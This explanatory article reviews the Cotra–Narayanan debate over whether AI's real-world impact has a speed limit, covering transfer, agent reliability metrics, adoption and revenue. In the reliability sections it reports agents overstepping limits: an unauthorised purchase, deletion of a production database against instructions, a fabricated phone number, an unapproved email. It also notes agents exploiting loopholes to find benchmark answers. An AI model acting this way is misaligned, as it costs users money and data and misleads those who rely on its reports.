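# Does AI progress have a speed limit? The debate between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan

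## The 2025 conversation and the idea of a speed limit

In April 2025 Asterisk Magazine published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) can change the world outside the laboratory. They discussed what might slow AI down, how much warning people would get of its most serious effects, and what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan used "speed limit" to mean anything outside an AI model that restricts how fast AI can improve at real tasks or change society. He thought these limits were strong because AI has to learn much of its work by doing it in real organisations, and because society takes decades to absorb a major technology. Cotra thought AI companies might get round both obstacles within a few years, with little warning to anyone outside them.

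Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. She now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's staff page, she assesses the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University. In November 2026 he co-founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research group. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced the lab.

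The idea of a speed limit comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in the same month as the conversation. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and that social effects are harder to foresee than technical progress.

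### Three stages, and what slows each

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their model from the study of how earlier technologies spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Diffusion is the social process through which use of the products spreads, and it can require changes to firms, laws and customs. They use a separate word, adoption, for the decision of one person or firm to start using a product. In a slide deck that is also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, like the essay, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and individuals using AI to make their own simple apps as an example of early adoption.

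Researchers can themselves slow invention by concentrating on fashionable ideas. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, and that a shortage of suitable hardware then delayed them further. But they say their case for slow impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mostly from deployment.

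At the innovation stage, the need to learn from real-world use limits the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within a few hours, but self-driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving from one round to the next. Booking travel is far less dangerous than driving, but errors still cost money, so few customers will let an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal) practise on them. This is one source of what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task sometimes and doing it dependably.

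Some of the knowledge AI would need is also hard to get. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even each firm. Privacy rules restrict what firms can share with AI companies. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to tests of economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

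Diffusion has its own limits, the first of which is safety testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute this to the difficulty developers of complex models have in anticipating everything that can go wrong in use, and to the caution enforced by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

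Their main example is a tool from Epic Systems, a medical software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. In testing, the model was therefore relying partly on evidence that someone had already spotted the illness, by which point a warning is of little use.

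Later evidence supports part of this account. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version. Epic released the new version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

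The case is good evidence that accuracy in a developer's tests may not carry over to a hospital ward, but much weaker evidence that worries about safety keep a flawed product from spreading. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the original tool, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. Complexity is also a poor explanation for the tool's failure, because it was a penalised logistic regression, a close relative of the simple techniques that the essay contrasts with complex models.

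Firms also have to reorganise, and the essay's example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran from one huge engine. The History News Network describes floors stacked around that engine and drive belts all turning at the same speed, so the flow of work had to follow the machinery. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

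At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the central system of shafts and belts, and they gained little. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, explained that going further did not pay because it meant scrapping plants that still worked. In the 1920s factories began to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that the change saved energy, but that its greater benefit was more output from the same capital and labour.

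A machine with its own motor did not have to stand where a shaft could reach it, so owners could lay out the whole factory around the production line. The Knight Institute essay adds that workers gained autonomy, managers had to hire and train differently, and industries learned by experiment what worked. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, electric power was, in the essay's phrase, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

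One cause of the delay was the cost of abandoning buildings and engines that still worked, which applies less to AI software that runs on computers a firm already owns. The other was that nobody yet knew how to organise work around the new machine, which applies at least as well to an office as to a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on this second cause. They point out that a company can release a product to everyone in a day, but people still need time to change their habits and to learn what the product gets wrong.

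Laws and norms change even more slowly, and sometimes only after an accident. The essay cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new restrictions, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Automated trading had already spread by then, so the rules limited its later use but did not delay its adoption.

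### Learning and uptake are separate limits

Arguments about AI's speed limit often conflate how fast AI can learn real tasks with how fast society adopts it. Cotra's opening question was about learning. She summarised Narayanan's view as being that developers must wait for data from real use, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs. Narayanan accepted this with one correction. He said programmers will not always have to write code by hand for unusual cases, because AI can learn to handle them, but it will often have to learn by doing real work inside real organisations. Cotra then asked about transfer, where skill gained on one kind of task carries over to another. If training on games, code and simulations transferred well enough to messier work, developers could skip much of the wait for real-world data, and both agreed this would count against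 the speed limit.

It would count against only one of the two limits, though. If a company trained a capable legal AI entirely in simulation, law firms, insurers and courts would still have to decide what to trust it with. And if a profession bought every AI product on the day of its release, its members would still have to wait for products that work.

The limits also compound. The Knight Institute essay describes innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop, in which developers learn from how people use their products and better products attract more use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, separates the claim that each advance has to wait until people have widely used the last one from the claim that each wait is long. The total delay is then roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. For example, if there were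 five rounds of four years each, the delay would be twenty years. Strong transfer might cut the number of rounds to one, and faster adoption would shorten each round. Sudden change would require far fewer rounds, much shorter ones, or both, and Cotra's opening question was about the number of rounds.

Narayanan's forecast for society relies more on the second. He told Cotra that AI's effect on the rest of the world will be gradual, whatever happens inside AI companies. He and Kapoor made the same case in September 2025, arguing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly but still held that human and organisational change would do more to set the pace. Fast technical progress alone therefore does not refute Narayanan. Cotra worries that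 AI companies will use AI mainly to improve AI before most other firms feel much effect, so slow adoption across the economy does not refute her view either.

### What the two agree on

Cotra described a future in which humans are chief executives in name only and let AI make the decisions, because every competitor does. She had expected Narayanan to be sceptical, but he replied that the world was definitely heading there. He compared it to the internet, without which no company could compete today.

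Narayanan objected to the idea that AI might become superhuman at running companies. He said that success in business is relative, so if every firm can use the same AI, it gives none of them an edge. He added that jobs and companies are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some tasks, people move to those it cannot yet do. Cotra granted that the standard would keep rising, but replied that a human without AI would still be unable to compete, however the advantage was divided among those who had it.

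Narayanan and Cotra disagreed about the pace of the change. Narayanan expected it to come gradually over decades and was not sure that it was a safety risk at all. Cotra saw a good chance that it would take "a short few years", too little time for governments to respond properly. She meant how long the transition would last, and did not think it had to begin at once. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, she said she expected that in the early 2030s AI would surpass the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer.

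Cotra and Narayanan expect different rates of change, so they also disagree about what is worth discussing now. Narayanan thinks a world of companies run entirely by AI is too distant to foresee, and that planning for it today would be futile. People in the 1760s could usefully have thought about an industrial world, he said, but they could not have predicted electricity or computers. His argument assumes that the transition will take decades. If it takes only a few years, waiting until that world is easier to foresee would use up much of the time for preparing.

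### Testing a worldview

Forecasters usually settle disagreements like this one with precise yes-or-no questions. Narayanan told Cotra that such questions are too narrow to capture their disagreement. The Knight Institute essay gives an example from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this forecast revealed little about whether AI would replace professionals, just as a high score on the bar exam reveals little about whether a model can practise law.

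Narayanan proposed comparing whole worldviews. Each side would state what it expects across a range of indicators, somebody would gather the data, and people would judge which worldview fits it better. The three-stage model is one reason to use several indicators, because each stage needs a different kind of measure. Narayanan's slides pair methods with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (which compare people who have a tool with people who do not), early adoption with surveys, and society's later adaptation with economic statistics. Benchmark scores can jump without any change in economic statistics.

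This approach relies on judgement, which leaves room for excuses. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a very weak claim about cause and effect, one that strikes many readers as almost tautological, and they do not tie it to any specific impact. Such a thesis is hard to prove wrong. They have since accepted a firmer condition in a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, says the normal-technology view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, learning and adapting at least as well as the best of them.

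Predictions for the next few years may not settle the debate any sooner than waiting a decade would. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. They have since been working on measures that could distinguish the two futures earlier. Cotra and Narayanan had already suggested some candidates to each other, including how well skills learned in simulation transfer to real work, whether anyone can build a reliable agent at any price, and how much authority AI companies give their own systems.

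## Whether AI must learn from real-world use

Narayanan argues that AI has to learn on the job because rare failures show up mostly in real use and take time to collect. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 bookings. Its developers would need about 30,000 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and more to check that they had fixed it.

Narayanan argued that research agents were more useful than shopping agents in early 2025 because their mistakes did less harm. A reader can ignore a bad report from a tool such as OpenAI's Deep Research, but a shopping agent spends the user's money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures from 2025. A newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it made a $31.43 purchase without permission. A coding assistant from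 the software company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

Narayanan also doubted that better reasoning could make up for not understanding context. He told Cotra that he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first. He wins every time, and when he asks why he is so good, the model may reply that he must be reading robot minds. It has not learned that the game only works if both players move at once, which a chat does not allow. In April 2025 a newer model, o3-mini, recognised that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still got confused about taking turns.

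### The case for transfer

Cotra thought developers might need far less real-world data than this suggests. AI companies were already using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Games and code suit this method because attempts are cheap to run and easy to score. Cotra suggested that after 10 million attempts at various video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, rather than 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. With her hypothetical numbers, a company that could collect 1,000 examples a day would need ten days instead of 27 years.

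Narayanan agreed that AI companies were pursuing this strategy, and said he had seen some of their executives say so. But he thought the companies had been forced, perhaps reluctantly, to work much harder on products than they had hoped.

Transfer is difficult for outsiders to test because, as Cotra pointed out, they do not know what a model was trained on. A model that appears to have carried a skill over from another area may have practised that skill directly in training.

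### The capability-reliability gap

Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected useful agents within a week because they thought only capability was missing. But developers ran into about half a dozen other barriers, including the capability-reliability gap. Agents also lacked context, were expensive, and were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Narayanan thinks the gap will probably take a long time to close, but he told Cotra that a long wait is "not logically required".

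Cotra doubted that developers would have to improve reliability separately for each task. She thought AI was already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but still below human level at one or two general abilities, mainly noticing and correcting its own errors, but also learning without large amounts of data. Once AI reached human level at these, she argued, it might become reliable at many tasks without developers gathering data on each.

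Error correction could make agents much more reliable on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. If the agent corrects none of its errors, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs 90% of them, uncorrected errors fall to 0.1% of steps, and it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999^100). Without error correction, developers would have to cut the agent's error rate at each step tenfold to get the same result.

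Errors are harder to correct in real tasks. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably misjudge its own work for the same reason, so it may miss the errors that matter. It also can't undo some errors, such as sending the wrong email or deleting the wrong data. Cotra's route to reliability should therefore work best in areas like programming, where mistakes are often visible and reversible, and worst in the high-stakes tasks that Narayanan emphasises.

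### Measuring reliability

Narayanan is one of the researchers who worked with Rabanser to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They devised twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and broken tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
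- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave each agent five rewordings of the instructions and deliberately made its tools fail with a probability of 20%.

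Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many failed when the team reworded a request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. On τ-bench, the most common safety violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

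Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. The team also closed loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers, sometimes directly from an online copy. The tracker does not yet cover the models that lead in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

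The range is narrow partly because of how the team defines reliability. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The tracker uses this formula, which corrects an earlier one that gave zero to every task with mixed results. An agent scores 1 if it fails all five attempts or succeeds in all five, but 0.36 if it succeeds in four. An agent that improves from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore becomes less consistent. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and an agent with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.81. The metric is useful for judging whether users can predict what an agent will do, but it could stay flat while the number of tasks that agents complete dependably grows quickly.

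Another of the twelve metrics measures something closer to the ability that Cotra thought was missing. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, then calculated how often a successful attempt received a higher rating than a failed one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, and no agent scores above 0.75. This evidence is indirect, because rating a finished task is different from catching an error halfway through. Still, it suggests that Cotra identified a real weakness, and that models had become much more capable without overcoming it.

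### Shopping agents and personal assistants

Cotra asked Narayanan whether an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding would change his view, even if it had to triple-check everything and was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

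No published test shows a shopping agent that meets this standard. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance for a simulated customer who volunteered only some of what they needed. Roberts reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (2026) that the agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and that the best two, running on models from Google and Meta, reached 82%. In many of the failures, the agent bought the wrong product or never suggested a suitable one. The five cheapest agents averaged 50% and the five most expensive 67%, so even the expensive ones failed about a third of the time. But Visa was comparing existing agents, and did not try to build the most reliable one possible at any price.

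Some failures of AI shopping agents have more to do with shops than with AI. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout*, only about 15% of merchants have product catalogues that software can read. A Visa executive said that agents using websites designed for people can fail somewhere in the purchase about 70% of the time. Visa is helping merchants fix this, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. But if the figures are roughly right, agents could become much more dependable once merchants rebuild their catalogues, even if the models don't improve.

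One experiment outside shopping nearly succeeded. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), again including Narayanan, asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had reached a decision.

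More worryingly, the agent's logs show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form, even though it had asked for help with the login details. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success shows that a task is feasible but is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed. The experiment therefore does not pass Narayanan's test, which requires an agent that people can depend on.

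In January 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that AI had an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, food, decorations and budget. She gave it a 20% chance of being able to organise a typical wedding with 100 guests by then.

Cotra scored these forecasts in August, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), and said it was unclear whether AI could handle the children's party. AI seemed able to do every part, but she knew of no example of it doing the whole job. She thought it might already be possible for someone willing to spend more effort and money than a children's party is worth. She considered the wedding still far off, and expected agents' weak reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size. Across all her forecasts for specific tasks, she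 thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but logistics was only roughly on schedule. Narayanan's test, a dependable agent at any price, has therefore not been met for either shopping or weddings.

Narayanan also accepted an easier test. If a general personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 could send emails and book flights straight away, and worked well enough that he would want to use it, he said that would be "a big shift". If developers overcame all the barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

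Several companies now sell assistants with this range. Booking.com launched Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). In November 2026 Google began adding a mode to Gemini that calls businesses and completes purchases within spending caps, according to Newsroom America. The underlying skills are improving quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

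In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) described an AI assistant called Instinct that tracked flight prices, claimed missing air miles, collected insurance quotes and built an interactive wedding invitation. It also emailed a company's press representative before Bhatia had approved the wording. Bhatia kept using it but told it to always ask first.

Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scored whether an assistant finished a task and whether it did anything the user had not agreed to. Even in this test, which Wajo designed, the company's own assistant completed only 71% of tasks. Its trust rate was 94%.

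Airlines can also refuse to deal with AI agents. By November 2026 United had banned them from booking flights on customers' behalf, as Stoltz reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026). A ban like this would stop even an agent that never made a mistake.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the result of the personal-assistant test is unclear. Assistants can now do the range of tasks Cotra described, and some people choose to use them, but it is not clear that they have overcome the reliability problem that made Narayanan sceptical.

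### Skills developed in the laboratory

Narayanan thought the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were self-driving, wedding planning and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

Self-driving companies rely heavily on simulation but still learn from real roads. 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) describes an AI-built virtual city that allows 100,000 kilometres of test driving a day, where cars brake suddenly and pedestrians step out from hidden places. Dent's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents.

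Waymo has also driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads, and says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that this experience shaped how it builds its AI. It now adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Ordinary failures still turn up in those miles. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. In June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on fast roads and keep going at speed. 具身研习社's *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) points out that both hazards are familiar and that developers would have included them in training. It argues that they can still cause new failures when combined with a particular speed, traffic pattern or temporary sign, and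 that developers should use simulation to turn each real failure into new training and tests. Simulation used this way shortens each round of learning, but developers still need real driving to find out what to simulate, so self-driving does not meet Narayanan's test.

Robotics offers better evidence for Cotra. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested whether language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

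Performance varied greatly between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models Artificial Analysis tested got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Results also depend on the software between the model and the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

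Language models are also getting better at controlling physical robots. The robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks that no earlier model had completed in XDOF's tests.

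Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

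Cotra's view would predict these results, since general models have overtaken specialised ones in an area where real-world data are slow and expensive to collect. Her caution still applies, because outsiders cannot tell how much robot data the models trained on. Success rates of 41% and 61% are also well short of what a household or factory would need. The laboratory test is still unmet, but robotics looks like the area most likely to meet it soon.

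Narayanan also suggested a test of learning from very little data. Using only a phrasebook, a model would have to become as fluent as a human speaker in a language that was absent from its training. Cotra knew of a similar experiment but found it unsatisfying because it did not aim for real fluency, and Narayanan agreed. As of 2025, no model had passed the phrasebook test, and it is unclear whether any could now.

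Cotra also looks to games for evidence, because they show whether an agent can improve through several hours of trial and error. She had given an 80% chance that in 2026 AI without special training would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Cotra counted this as a success, and thought Fable's time was close to what a ten-year-old would need.

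Pokémon is an old game with many published guides, so a model may remember parts of the solution. This is less of a problem in two other tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model worked out unfamiliar games by keeping compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, in a notation it had invented. Cotra also set a harder test using Slay the Spire 2, a recent card game with much less written about it. In the results she reviewed in August, agents won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting, even with software built specially for the game. She had asked for results comparable to a top player's after 50 hours of practice, and judged that agents were still well below that level.

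## Slow adoption, or sudden change from inside AI companies

Part of Narayanan's case for gradual change rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test in clinical trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process shrinks from 10 years to 7.3. Even instant discovery would still leave seven years of trials. AI might also help by finding more drugs, or ones less likely to fail in trials, but patients would wait nearly as long for each of them.

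Halving the length of the trials would save 3.5 years, more than the tenfold gain in discovery would. Kapoor and colleagues used clinical trials as an example when they announced STABL, the research group that Narayanan co-founded. They think people who identify a bottleneck too often stop there. STABL wants to study what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could work differently. On this view, the speed limit depends partly on political choices, although reforming a regulator can take years.

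The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, doubts that most adoption has to go through such slow institutions. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the pair's essay looked only at the most cautious. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask ChatGPT. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

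In a related point, Cotra told Narayanan that the most conservative professions determine when AI replaces the last human job, but she was asking where AI's first explosive consequences would appear. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so the usual reasons for slow adoption apply least to them.

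### Use, productivity and revenue

Counting users can make adoption look further along than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which implied a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The AI Futures Project replied that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is a fair objection, but a large effect should still show up in what people produce. The figures also describe chatbot use in 2024, before agents could do much useful work.

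Programmers have adopted AI more than most professions have, and their experience gives some support to Narayanan. In a METR trial that Cotra discussed in 2025, developers who could use AI finished their tasks more slowly than those who could not, though she did not expect the slowdown to last. Narayanan wrote that by September 2026, AI was writing close to 100% of the code at many companies. These companies still needed software engineers, however, and were releasing software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

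AI companies report much larger gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter in June 2026 as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. But code has become easy to produce, so its volume is a weak measure of its value.

The share of work that AI does can also mislead. Cotra gave Narayanan the example of a proposed milestone based on the percentage of real software issues on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one type of issue, programmers will hand over all issues of that type and spend their own time on the rest. The remaining issues will always be those that AI can't yet solve, however much work it has taken on.

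AI companies' revenue has grown faster than Cotra expected. In December 2024 she forecast that the leading companies would reach $17 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reportedly reached $30.5 billion, measured as December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra cautioned on Planned Obsolescence that the 2024 starting figure she had been given, $4.5 billion, was probably too low and that $6.4 billion might be closer. Applying her growth rate to the higher figure would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

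The higher starting figure implies that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated similar growth of 4.7-fold for frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. He estimated that revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the early months of 2026. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion in annualised revenue, whereas eightfold growth over the full year would produce about $244 billion.

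Customers are therefore adopting AI quickly, and Todd thinks competition from free models keeps the price of AI below its value. But $30.5 billion is only about 0.03% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Revenue can grow at this rate for several years before AI transforms most industries, so these figures are compatible with both forecasts. They are evidence against the idea that caution will keep most customers away.

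### How impact could be back-loaded

Cotra's main worry is that AI's impact will be back-loaded. In the path she described to Narayanan, most of the change happens inside AI companies first:

1. AI companies use their systems mainly to speed up research on AI and on the hardware it runs on.
2. They sell enough products to keep investors interested, but put off difficult ones. A great personal assistant is hard to build now and would be much easier to build with the stronger AI they hope to have later.
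3. Their systems become general and robust, and learn new tasks from a few examples. They acquire these abilities almost entirely from simulations and from work inside the company.
4. The companies then turn to the wider economy, with AI far more flexible than anything that earlier products had prepared people for.

The companies would keep selling products on this path, so it does not depend on complete secrecy. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that a company with a large enough lead could keep its best systems to itself and release something only slightly better than its competitors' products.

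Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because the need to learn through deployment would block the third step and market pressure had already undermined the second. He also questioned why AI's uneven abilities would even out, since reasoning models were improving most on problems with clear answers, which seemed to make the unevenness worse. Cotra replied that they might even out all at once, because a truly general system is what companies most want and are working towards.

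The AI Futures Project thinks the need for deployment depends on how much data AI requires. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and the team sees no reason why future AI should always need more. This is a good reply to the claim that learning must take decades, but it does not show when AI will become that efficient. Teenagers also have years of experience of the physical world before they start learning to drive.

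So far the second step looks wrong. Revenue has grown several-fold each year, and companies are selling the kind of personal assistant that Cotra thought they might not bother to build. But Todd points out that revenue pays for more computing power, so a company that sells a lot can also do more research.

Narayanan's forecast of gradual effects outside AI companies is part of a much larger disagreement about economic growth that Cotra and Rob Wiblin discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some experts expect advanced AI to add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth at its peak, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000% a year or more. Wiblin described this as roughly a thousandfold disagreement among people who have heard each other's arguments.

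Cotra thinks the two sides start from different stretches of history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They explain this by a feedback loop: more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to build more AI and robots, the loop could run again without waiting for human population growth.

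Each side also explains why it thinks the other is wrong. The first side says people have always predicted revolutions and forgotten the obstacles. The second says sceptics list obstacles that might hold growth below 1,000% but give no reason why it should stay near 2%. Cotra says she leans towards the second side. The loop she describes includes factories, mines and power stations as well as software, so faster AI research would be only its first part.

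### What is visible inside AI companies

Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose they could look inside AI companies and found AI rapidly gaining authority over many kinds of work, including leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

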